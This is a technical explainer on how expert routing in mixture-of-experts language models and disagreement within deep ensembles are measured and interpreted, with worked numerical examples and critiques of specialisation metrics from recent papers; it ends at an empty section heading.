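# Expert routing and ensemble disagreement as measures of internal heterogeneity in neural networks

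## What are expert routing and ensemble disagreement, and what might they reveal?

Some neural networks contain many similarly built sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each input. Expert routing is the record of which experts ran on which input. Ensemble disagreement is the extent to which several networks, trained separately for the same task, differ in their predictions on the same input. Engineers run only a few experts at a time to reduce the computation a large model needs, and they average the predictions of several networks because this tends to improve accuracy. Researchers also treat routing and disagreement as evidence about whether a network does its task in one way or in several.

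Internal heterogeneity is the degree to which a network, or a set of networks trained the same way, handles its task using several distinct procedures, called computational modes.

Suppose a network labels each noun in an English sentence singular or plural, and training has left it with two rules. If a word like "this" or "these" comes before the noun, the network uses that word's number (the neighbour rule). Otherwise, it labels the noun plural if the noun ends in s (the ending rule). The neighbour rule correctly labels "sheep" plural in "these sheep". The ending rule correctly labels "dogs" plural in "dogs bark", but it also wrongly labels "lens" plural in "the lens broke". The network therefore has two computational modes, each covering part of the inputs. Someone with only its routing record, or only a second network trained the same way, might or might not be able to discover this.

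### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates that vector in a series of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two steps. An attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's hidden state, so in "these sheep" the vector for "sheep" can include information about "these". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds each step's output to the vector that step received.

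In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because the design doesn't assign each one a subject.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the computation that most recent models share. It begins with the router, a matrix $P$ with one row for each expert. Multiplying the token's hidden state $h$ by this matrix gives one score per expert:

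$$g = P h$$

Roughly speaking, an expert scores high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that expert's row. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set $S$, and converts their scores into routing weights. The usual tool for this is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$s_e = \frac{\exp(g_e)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(g_j)}$$

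Each selected expert then processes $h$, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The two highest-scoring experts run, with routing weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not used for this token. Some designs instead apply the softmax to all four scores before selecting and do not rescale afterwards, which gives the same two experts weights of 0.64 and 0.23. A statistic computed from routing weights therefore means slightly different things in different models.

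The model selects experts separately for each token in every MoE layer, and the sequence of experts a token visits from layer to layer is its expert path. The larger model described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) selects 6 of 384 experts per token in each layer, which allows about 4.3 trillion different selections in a single layer and far more paths through the whole network. With so many possibilities, the fact that two inputs activate different sets of experts is by itself almost no evidence of anything.

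Unusually, the first three MoE layers of the same model have no learned router. Instead, a fixed hash function, a formula that spreads inputs over the available slots, selects experts based only on the token's identity. In those layers, "sheep" goes to the same experts whether or not "these" precedes it, so their routing cannot reflect the neighbour rule.

Many models also contain shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced them and also divided the layer into more, smaller experts. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), shared experts hold common knowledge so that each routed expert doesn't need its own copy. They add the term $\sum_j \mathrm{FFN}^{\text{shared}}_j(h)$ to the layer's output. DeepSeek-V4 has one shared expert per layer. Not all developers use them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts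 Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active, and no shared expert. Shared experts limit what can be inferred about modes from routing, because if the ending rule sat in a shared expert, the routing record would contain no sign of it.

### Why training pushes the router towards balance

Without a constraint, a router tends to send most inputs to the same few experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed this in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* and explained it as a feedback loop. Experts that are chosen more often early on receive more training, become better, and so are chosen even more often, while the rest are wasted. To counter this, they added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to how unequal the experts' total routing weights were in each batch. A second penalty evened out the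 number of examples per expert, because one expert can receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small weights, which loads the hardware unevenly even when their totals are equal.

A penalty of this kind is a load-balancing loss. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, give a common later form:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

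Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the sum is 0.25 when they are perfectly balanced and 1 when the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. Some newer models rely mainly on a bias added to each expert's score, which training adjusts according to how many tokens the expert has been receiving. DeepSeek-V4 combines such a bias with a very weak balancing loss.

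Part of the evenness in any routing record comes from this pressure and would be there whatever the task required. Zhang and colleagues also note that the pressure can work against specialisation, which here means that an expert's inputs or outputs differ measurably from the average for its layer.

### From vowels to language models

Dividing a task among experts is a much older idea than the transformer. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) trained several small networks with a "gating network", the ancestor of the router, which set each one's weight for a given input. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that the division of labour depended on the error that training minimised. If training rewards only a correct weighted sum, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, and many experts take part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead penalised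 each expert for its own error, so that each had to produce the whole answer. The experts then competed, and the system tended to assign each case to one of them.

Their test is a real counterpart to the invented noun network. The system had to distinguish four vowels, recorded from 75 speakers, using two acoustic frequencies. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and each expert could separate classes only with a single straight line. Different experts came to handle different pairs, although nobody had specified the pairs in advance.

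In the simulation that the paper follows most closely, three experts stayed active for the two pairs because two of them each handled part of one slightly curved boundary. Counting the active experts would therefore have overstated the number of subtasks. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data as ordinary single networks, but both reached 90% accuracy on new speakers, so test accuracy did not reveal the mixtures' internal division.

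In that system every expert still ran on nearly every input, so adding experts increased the computation required. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues avoided this by running only the few top-scoring experts for each input. They placed layers with up to thousands of experts inside language and translation models, the largest with 137 billion parameters, and reported that the experts tended to specialise by syntax and meaning. They also returned to combining the experts' outputs in a weighted sum. Each expert used in a modern MoE layer produces one of several vectors that the layer adds together in the middle of a much larger computation, rather than an answer of its own.

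MoE is now the dominant design among large language models whose architecture is disclosed. The ByteByteGo newsletter article *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that every major open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses it. DeepSeek-V4's larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. A smaller model, described in the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), has 125 billion and uses 6 billion. Researchers can therefore get routing records for many widely used models with little extra computation, which partly explains the records' appeal as evidence.

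### Deep ensembles

An ensemble is a set of complete predictors for the same task, called its members. Researchers were already studying ensembles of neural networks in the early 1990s. In the mid-1990s, Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that combining identical networks adds no information, so an ensemble helps only if its members disagree somewhere. For tasks with numerical outputs, they proved that the squared error of the averaged prediction equals the average squared error of the members minus a term for their disagreement, which they called ambiguity. Computing the ambiguity requires inputs but no correct answers.

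The version in common use today comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their recipe is to train several networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the same data. Only the random seed differs, and with it the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' predicted probabilities:

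$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

If an ensemble's five members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 that a noun is plural, the ensemble's average is 0.6. The average would be the same if all five members gave 0.6, so measuring disagreement requires looking at each member's output.

A change of seed is enough because training runs from different starting points can end in different solution basins, which are regions of parameter values with low training loss where a run can end. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each member its own random resample of the data, a standard method with other kinds of predictor, and found that it made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

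*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) describes both ensembles and mixtures of experts (MoEs) as weighted combinations of several networks' outputs. The weights are equal and fixed in an ensemble, while in an MoE a router computes them from the input. For this report, the differences between the two matter more than this similarity. Members of a deep ensemble train independently, and each one runs on every input and gives a full answer. The experts in an MoE layer train together, most of them are inactive on any given input, and those that run give partial results.

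### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Softmax routing weights and predicted probabilities are both lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and two standard quantities describe such lists. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution $p$ spreads over the options:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A prediction of 0.9 for "plural" and 0.1 for "singular" has an entropy of 0.47 bits. An even split has 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and a fully confident prediction has zero.

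The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ is 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ in this example gives 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Papers that use natural logarithms report values about 0.69 times as large.

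### Three senses of internal heterogeneity

The claim that a network "works in several ways" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

| Sense | What stays the same | What varies | Measure that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs use different parameters | The network | The input | Expert routing |
| Different training runs reach different solutions | The task, data and architecture | The random seed | Ensemble disagreement |
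| Components of one network give rival answers | The network and the input | The component | Neither one directly |

Suppose that the noun network is a transformer with MoE layers, and that it routes nouns after "these" to one group of experts and bare nouns to another. That routing would fit a network with two rules, but it would also fit a network with only one. The attention step leaves a trace of "these" in the noun's hidden state, and the router's scores depend on the hidden state whether or not anything later uses that trace. There is a similar dispute over real models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one line of research that treats each expert as a unit of specialisation and another that ties routing to token identity and to the geometry of hidden states. Routing could also fail to reveal two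 rules that do exist. Both could sit inside the same expert, or in the attention steps, and the routing would then look the same for every noun even though the network used two procedures.

A second training run might produce a network with the same two rules and the same boundary between them. The two networks would then agree on every noun, so disagreement would be zero even though each has two computational modes. Or the second run might produce a network with only the ending rule. The networks would then differ on "these sheep", which one labels plural and the other singular, but agree on "these dogs", where they use different rules and get the same result. Disagreement depends on which inputs are tested, and a test set with few irregular nouns would make these two networks look nearly identical.

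The example would need to change for one network to contain rival answers. Suppose that both rules run on every noun and a later layer determines the output. On "these sheep", one component pushes towards "plural" and another towards "singular", and the output is "plural". The routing record lists the experts that ran but not which answer each one supported, and a comparison with a second network covers only final predictions. Detecting the conflict would require a way to read an answer from each component. That was easy in the 1991 system, because every expert produced a complete answer. In a modern MoE layer, an expert's output is a vector that is summed with others, and it is not obvious that this vector amounts to an answer.

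## How is expert routing turned into a number?

For each token, the router in every MoE layer selects experts and assigns them weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that appears in many routing studies, has 48 such layers and selects 8 experts in each, making 384 selections per token. Researchers have to condense these selections and weights before they can interpret them, but they have not agreed on how. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) note in *MoE Routing Testbed* that no measure of specialisation is widely accepted. Different statistics keep different parts of the routing data, so two of them can support opposite conclusions about the same model.

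A small invented example shows how this happens. A layer has four experts, runs one of them on each token, and processes equal amounts of legal text and recipes. The table gives the share of tokens each expert receives.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recipes | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.10 |

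### How evenly the layer uses its experts

The entries in the table are usage frequencies. If $m_{t,e}$ is 1 when the router selects expert $e$ for token $t$ and 0 otherwise, then over $T$ tokens with $k$ selections each,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{t,e}$$

Some papers don't divide by $k$, so their frequencies sum to $k$ instead of 1. This is harmless in a bar chart, but it multiplies any divergence computed from the frequencies by $k$.

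The entropy of these frequencies measures how widely the layer spreads its work across experts. In the example, it is 1.71 bits out of a possible 2 for both legal text and recipes. The values are equal because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which experts hold them. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, computed usage entropy for each of several languages but treated it as a supplementary signal because it does not distinguish experts that serve one language from experts that serve all of them.

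The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, answers much the same question:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |p_i - p_j|}{2E\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many experts receives everything. In the example, it is 0.33 for each domain and 0.26 for the two pooled. Pooling makes the routing look more even because experts 2 and 3 are used heavily in different domains. Falke and colleagues use a simpler measure, expert utilisation, which adds up the experts' shares after capping each at $1/E$. It is 0.70 for either domain and 0.80 for both together. They warn that such values vary strongly with the set of tokens used, and they always compute theirs over a whole training batch.

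"Routing entropy" can also mean the entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token, averaged over tokens. This measures how evenly the router spreads probability across experts for each token. It can be low even when all experts are used equally overall. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports several of these statistics for a model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. In the last layer, the Gini coefficient of usage was 0.29, the router's highest probability averaged 0.09, and the routing entropy was 4.92 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The paper describes this entropy as approaching the maximum of 6.93, but raising $e$ to the power of 4.92 gives an effective number of only 137 options out of 1,024. If usage were confined to so few experts, the Gini coefficient would be far higher than 0.29, so the entropy presumably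 describes single tokens and the Gini coefficient all tokens together.

### How far use depends on the input

An evenly used layer might treat all inputs alike or might divide them sharply. Mutual information separates these cases. For an expert $e$ and an input category $c$, such as a domain or a language,

$$I(E;C) = \sum_c p(c) \sum_e p(e \mid c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(e \mid c)}{p(e)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one category's usage from the pooled usage, and the outer sum averages it over categories. The result is zero when usage is the same in every category. It cannot exceed the entropy of the categories, which is 1 bit for two equally common categories.

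In the example, experts 1 and 4 contribute nothing, because their frequencies in legal text equal their pooled frequencies and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Expert 2 contributes $0.35\log_2(0.35/0.225) = 0.223$ and expert 3 contributes $0.10\log_2(0.10/0.225) = -0.117$, for a total of 0.106. In recipes, the contributions of experts 2 and 3 are swapped and the total is the same, so the mutual information is about 0.11 bits.

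A routing record can clearly reveal the topic of a page even when the dependence per token is weak. Someone who saw which expert ran on one token and guessed the domain would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But in a hundred tokens of legal text, about 35 would be routed to expert 2 and 10 to expert 3, and if the routing choices were independent, comparing the two counts would identify the domain almost every time.

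The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions through their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \parallel q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with base-2 logarithms it never exceeds 1. For two equally common domains it equals the mutual information, so it is again 0.106 here. Chen and colleagues used it to compare languages and reported 1 minus the divergence as routing similarity. On that scale, legal text and recipes would have a similarity of 0.89.

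Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, apply the same divergence in the other direction. They fix an expert and ask what kinds of token it receives. If $P_i(c)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that fall in category $c$, and $Q$ is the average of these distributions over all experts in the layer, the expert's specialisation score is

$$S_i = \mathrm{JSD}(P_i \parallel Q)$$

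Legal tokens make up 78% of the tokens that expert 2 receives, which gives it a score of 0.06. Expert 3 has the same score, and experts 1 and 4 have zero. Herbst and colleagues made their categories by grouping the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. The number of clusters changes the result a great deal, so a score means little unless the number of categories is reported with it. One expert scored 0.012 with 10 clusters and 0.065 with 5,000.

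*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), a report on an open model with 64 experts per layer, defines domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert. By that definition, expert 1 is the most specialised in the example, because it receives 45% of legal text and 45% of recipes. By the score of Herbst and colleagues, it is not specialised at all. The *OLMoE* figure should therefore be compared with the figures for other domains and with its chance level, which is 12.5% when the router selects 8 of 64 experts.

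Other measures also use the mix of tokens within each expert but summarise it in less detail. Falke and colleagues define routing purity as the largest domain share for each expert, averaged over experts. In the example it is 0.64, and the minimum with two equal domains is 0.5. The average gives an expert with ten tokens the same weight as one with ten million. Chen and colleagues add up an expert's usage frequencies over ten languages and call the expert exclusive to a language that accounts for more than 0.4 of the total. In a later experiment with two languages, they set the threshold at 0.7. Expert 2 would count as exclusive to legal text under either threshold, although it processes barely a third of that text.

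### Why a rarely used expert looks specialised

Suppose the router assigned tokens at random and one expert received only four. In 6 cases out of 16, two would be legal and two from recipes, and the expert would score zero. In 8 cases the split would be three to one, which gives a score of 0.049. In the remaining 2 cases all four would come from the same domain, and the score would be 0.311. The average is 0.063, slightly higher than the 0.061 scored by Expert 2, which has a real preference for legal text.

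With 400 tokens instead of four, the average chance score falls to about 0.0005. For $C$ categories and $n$ tokens it is roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{8n\ln 2}$$

as long as $n$ is much larger than $C$. Fine categories therefore need far more data than coarse ones. In a sample of a million tokens, an average expert in the *OLMoE* model receives 125,000. With 5,000 clusters its chance score would be about 0.007, and an expert with a tenth of that load would score roughly ten times as much.

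Herbst and colleagues correct for this with a simulated random expert. For a real expert that has processed $n_i$ tokens, they draw $n_i$ tokens at random according to the layer's average distribution $Q$ and compute the score of the draw. The expected score over such draws is the baseline:

$$\hat S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(\hat P_{B_i} \parallel Q)\big], \qquad X_{B_i} \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(n_i, Q)$$

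Here $X_{B_i}$ is the simulated counts, and $\hat P_{B_i}$ is the same counts expressed as shares. The reported score is the raw score minus $\hat S_i$.

This removes the bias on average but leaves the scatter. One in eight experts that receive four tokens at random would still score about 0.25 after the subtraction, so for rarely used experts it would be safer to check how often the simulation produces a score as high as the real one. The simulation also treats tokens as independent draws, but real tokens come in documents. The mix of topics in a thousand tokens varies much more from sample to sample when they come from five documents than when they come from a thousand. The baseline is then too low, and some of the remaining excess comes from which documents were sampled.

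Mutual information has the same upward bias in small samples. Muennighoff and colleagues' measure of vocabulary specialisation, which is the share of a word piece's occurrences that go to one expert, has it too. If a word piece occurs once, some expert receives 100% of its occurrences. Their list of the word pieces that particular experts specialise in leaves out any word piece with fewer than ten occurrences.

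### Comparing two domains or two passages

Often the question is how alike two inputs are in their use of experts. Cosine similarity treats the two lists of frequencies as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_e p_e q_e}{\sqrt{\sum_e p_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e q_e^2}}$$

For legal text and recipes, the numerator is $0.45^2 + 0.35 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.35 + 0.10^2 = 0.2825$. Both vectors have a squared length of 0.345, so the cosine similarity is $0.2825/0.345$, or about 0.82. Frequencies are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below zero, and any expert used heavily in both domains raises it. Subtracting the even share of 0.25 from every frequency first would lower the similarity to 0.34.

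Jaccard overlap compares sets of experts instead. It divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Expert 1 is the busiest in both domains, so the top-1 sets are identical and their overlap is 1. The top-2 sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. They share one of the three experts they contain between them, so their overlap is one third.

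All four figures reflect the same difference between the domains, which is that a quarter of the tokens go to expert 2 in legal text and to expert 3 in recipes. The top-1 overlap depends only on which expert comes first, so it is complete and would suggest that the router ignores the domain. The overlap of one third would suggest two largely separate groups of experts, because it counts the exchange of expert 2 for expert 3 regardless of how many tokens are involved and gives no extra weight to expert 1, which handles more tokens than either. The cosine weights each expert by the product of its two frequencies, so expert 1 supplies most of the total and the domains look similar. Experts 1 and 4 add nothing to the mutual information because their use does not change, and the other experts add only a small amount per token.

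Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick let the size of the set vary with how concentrated the usage is. They take the smallest set of most-used experts that together account for a share $p$ of all selections, usually 0.8, and compute the Jaccard overlap of these top-p sets. They consider this easier to interpret than the cosine, but the result still depends on the threshold. In the example, the overlap is 1 for $p = 0.4$, one third for $p = 0.7$, and 1 again for $p = 0.95$, when both sets contain every expert. Reporting the overlap over a range of thresholds would avoid basing a conclusion on a single one.

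A comparison of domain averages leaves out how much the inputs within a domain vary. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, include this variation by computing a silhouette score. For one input, let $a$ be its average distance from the other inputs in its own domain, and $b$ its average distance from the inputs of the nearest other domain. They use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The score is

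$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the mean over all inputs in a domain describes how clearly the domain stands apart. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative when inputs resemble another domain more than their own. Because it is a ratio, it does not depend on the absolute size of the differences. Distances of 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.33, and so do distances of 0.002 and 0.003, where the routing would be almost identical throughout. Adding a closely related domain to the study can also lower the score of an existing one without any change in its routing.

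### Co-activation and router saturation

Where the router selects several experts per token, some of them may regularly run together. Muennighoff and colleagues define the co-activation of experts $i$ and $j$ as the share of $i$'s activations in which $j$ is also active:

$$\mathrm{Coact}(i,j) = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

Co-activation is asymmetric. If expert $i$ runs on 1,000 tokens, expert $j$ on 100, and both on 90, their co-activation is 9% as a share of $i$'s tokens and 90% as a share of $j$'s. A high value may mean that the two experts form a unit, or only that one of them runs on nearly every token. With 8 of 64 experts active per token, each active expert runs alongside seven of the other 63, so the average co-activation is 11% even if the router has no preference for particular pairs.

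Averages over all pairs can mislead more seriously. If a model selects 4 of 256 experts for each token, it runs 6 of the 32,640 possible pairs, so the average co-activation (the frequency with which a pair runs on the same token) is about 0.00018 whichever experts the router selects. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports an average of about 0.0002 for such models and concludes that the router selects experts largely independently. But only the spread around that average could show whether some experts tend to be selected together.

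Router saturation concerns training. For each token $x$, Muennighoff and colleagues take the set $A_t(x)$ of experts that the router selects at an intermediate checkpoint $t$, and count how many of them are also in the set $A_{\text{end}}(x)$ that it selects when training ends. They add up these counts over $N$ tokens and divide by the number of selections:

$$R_t = \frac{\sum_{x} |A_t(x) \cap A_{\text{end}}(x)|}{kN}$$

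For their model, chance agreement is 12.5% for the full set of eight and 1.6% for the top expert alone. After 1% of training, saturation of the full set had already reached about 60%. Saturation shows when the router settles, but not whether its division of the tokens is meaningful, since an arbitrary assignment that never changed would have a saturation of 100%. Saturation also uses a different denominator from Jaccard overlap, so two sets of eight that share six experts have a saturation of 0.75 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.6.

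The same name can refer to different formulas in different papers. The cosine-similarity paper follows *OLMoE* in reporting "router saturation" and "vocabulary specialization", but its router saturation is a normalised entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, not a comparison of checkpoints. Its vocabulary specialisation is also an entropy, so lower values mean more specialisation, whereas in *OLMoE* higher values do.

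### Agreement of whole expert paths

Everything so far concerns one layer at a time. To follow tokens through the network, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, record the top expert $e_l$ at each layer $l$ and define the frequency of a path as the share of tokens that follow it exactly:

$$\mathrm{freq}(\mathbf{e}) = \frac{|\{x : (E_1(x), \dots, E_L(x)) = \mathbf{e}\}|}{|\{x\}|}$$

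From these frequencies they compute a path entropy and the share of tokens that follow the most frequent paths. A model with 24 layers of 16 experts has about $10^{29}$ possible paths, so any sample of text will use a tiny fraction of them, even if the routing has no structure.

The entropy estimate has a related problem because the sample size limits how high it can be. Gu and colleagues used about 7 million tokens and obtained 22.2 bits for an ordinary model and 21.1 bits for their own design, in which neighbouring layers share a router. If every token followed a different path, the estimate would be $\log_2 7{,}000{,}000$, or 22.7 bits, the maximum for a sample of that size. The ordinary model's value is so close to this maximum that it mainly reflects the sample size. The lower value does show that tokens share paths more often in the new design, but the conclusion that the effective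 number of paths halves holds only for this sample.

Exact agreement between paths is more informative when the paths are shorter. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) used the top experts in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and grouped about 10 million tokens by identical path. Two tokens that differ at even one of these layers fall into different groups. If two tokens had a 90% chance of agreeing at each layer, independently of the other layers, they would agree at all nine layers only 39% of the time, and at all layers of a 24-layer path only 8% of the time. Exact matching therefore groups tokens with very similar routing, but leaves out many whose routing is nearly as similar.

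Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, use a less strict measure. At each layer, they find the most common top expert among a concept's tokens and the share of tokens that chose it. The average share over layers, which they also call purity, was 0.47 for religious words and 0.19 for generic ones. They assign the concept the path made up of the most common expert at each layer, though possibly no token follows that path. For example, if three tokens take the paths A-A-B, A-B-A and B-A-A, the most common expert is A at every layer, but no token takes the path A-A-A.

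Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so expert 5 in one layer has no special connection with expert 5 in the next. Gu and colleagues therefore matched the numbering across layers before measuring how consistently tokens stayed with the same expert. Comparisons between separately trained models need a similar step.

### Choices that come before the formula

The entropy depends on which experts are included and how they are weighted. For the earlier example's router scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, with two experts selected, it is 1 bit if the selected experts count equally, 0.84 bits if they count by routing weight, and 1.39 bits if the softmax covers all four experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues use the full distribution because it preserves the router's ranking of all the experts. However, it includes experts that did not run, which hold 13% of the probability in this example, so it describes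 how the router scored the experts more than the computation that took place. A statistic based on the top expert alone omits seven of the eight experts that run in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A second choice is whether to measure routing over a passage or for each token. Averaging over a passage produces a stable profile but discards which token went to which expert. Two sentences could have identical profiles even if one sends its nouns to the experts that the other uses for verbs. Measuring overlap between tokens keeps this information, but the scale can be confusing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick define the "Hamming similarity" between two tokens as the number of experts they share divided by the number of experts in the layer. If each token is routed to 8 of 128 experts, two tokens with identical routing have a similarity of only 0.0625.

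The choice of tokens to average over can matter as much. Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded routing only at the last token of each input, and their main data were multiple-choice questions. The model is about to answer at that point, and if the questions share a template, the last token may be the same in law and in biology. Routing could then look uniform across subjects even if it differed throughout the body of the questions. Statistics from the prompt alone are limited in a similar way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that pairs of prompts with nearly identical expert use could diverge sharply once the model began generating text.

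Researchers also have to decide what to compare the routing with. Muennighoff and colleagues measured vocabulary specialisation for both the input token and the token the model predicts next, and found that routing in later layers depended more on the predicted token. An expert that looks unspecialised when measured by input tokens may therefore still specialise in certain predicted tokens.

### Selection and contribution

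Even a complete record of selections leaves out what the selected experts did. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure the contribution of expert $i$ to token $x$ by the length of the weighted vector that it adds to the hidden state:

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight and the second factor is the length of the output vector. An expert with a routing weight of 0.73 and an output of length 2 contributes 1.46. One with a weight of only 0.27 and an output of length 10 contributes 2.7, nearly twice as much. Selection by itself does not guarantee that an expert does anything noticeable, since its output may be close to zero. The "Expert Contribution Index" of Wang, Xu and colleagues is an average of router probabilities and does not include the output, so despite its name it belongs with the measures of selection.

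A vector's length doesn't measure its direction, so two experts could both have high contributions even if their large vectors cancelled each other and hardly changed the layer's output. Herbst and colleagues use a technique called the logit lens to find which tokens an expert's output promotes. They multiply the output by the matrix that normally turns the model's final hidden state into scores for the next token, and list the tokens with the highest scores. They then compute a Jensen–Shannon score for these promoted tokens in the same way as for the tokens that the expert receives.

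The two scores can differ widely. With 5,000 clusters, one late expert that favours closing brackets in mathematical typesetting scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for those it promoted. Another, which mostly receives fragments of Asian and African names, scored 0.176 for received tokens and 0.130 for promoted ones. The name expert therefore ranks as more specialised than the bracket expert by routing, but less specialised by output. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where hidden states are still far from the form that the final matrix normally takes as input, so Herbst and colleagues rely mainly on the score for received tokens in those layers.

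## Do experts specialise, and in what?

Two reports from 2024 differ on whether experts divide the work by subject, with one handling biology, for example, and another law. Jiang and colleagues, who developed the open model Mixtral, were surprised to see no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted in Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026). Muennighoff and colleagues found more division by domain in OLMoE. Both findings can be true because the models differ. Mixtral runs 2 of its 8 experts on each token, so an average expert processes a quarter of all text, which leaves little room to specialise in a narrow subject. An average OLMoE expert processes an eighth.

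Routing can also depend on meaning without following topics. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in "sound carries well over water". They prompted six models to define the word and counted how many experts each pair of prompts shared. The overlap, corrected for chance, was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. In a second experiment, they kept the sentence and changed the word. Replacing "glorious" with a near-synonym like "splendid" preserved more of the routing than replacing it with "notable". Both effects were small, a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical selections, but they appeared in all six models, including two sizes of Mixtral, and were generally largest in the middle layers.

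Another early observation was that models rely heavily on a few experts. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts, and found that very few of them accounted for over half of the routing decisions in each domain tested. It also found that the hidden state after adding only the top expert's output had a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 with the hidden state after adding all six outputs. However, both vectors contain the hidden state that entered the layer, so they would be similar even if the experts' outputs had little in common. Better evidence of this reliance is that running one expert instead of six raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 5%.

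### The same experts for every subject?

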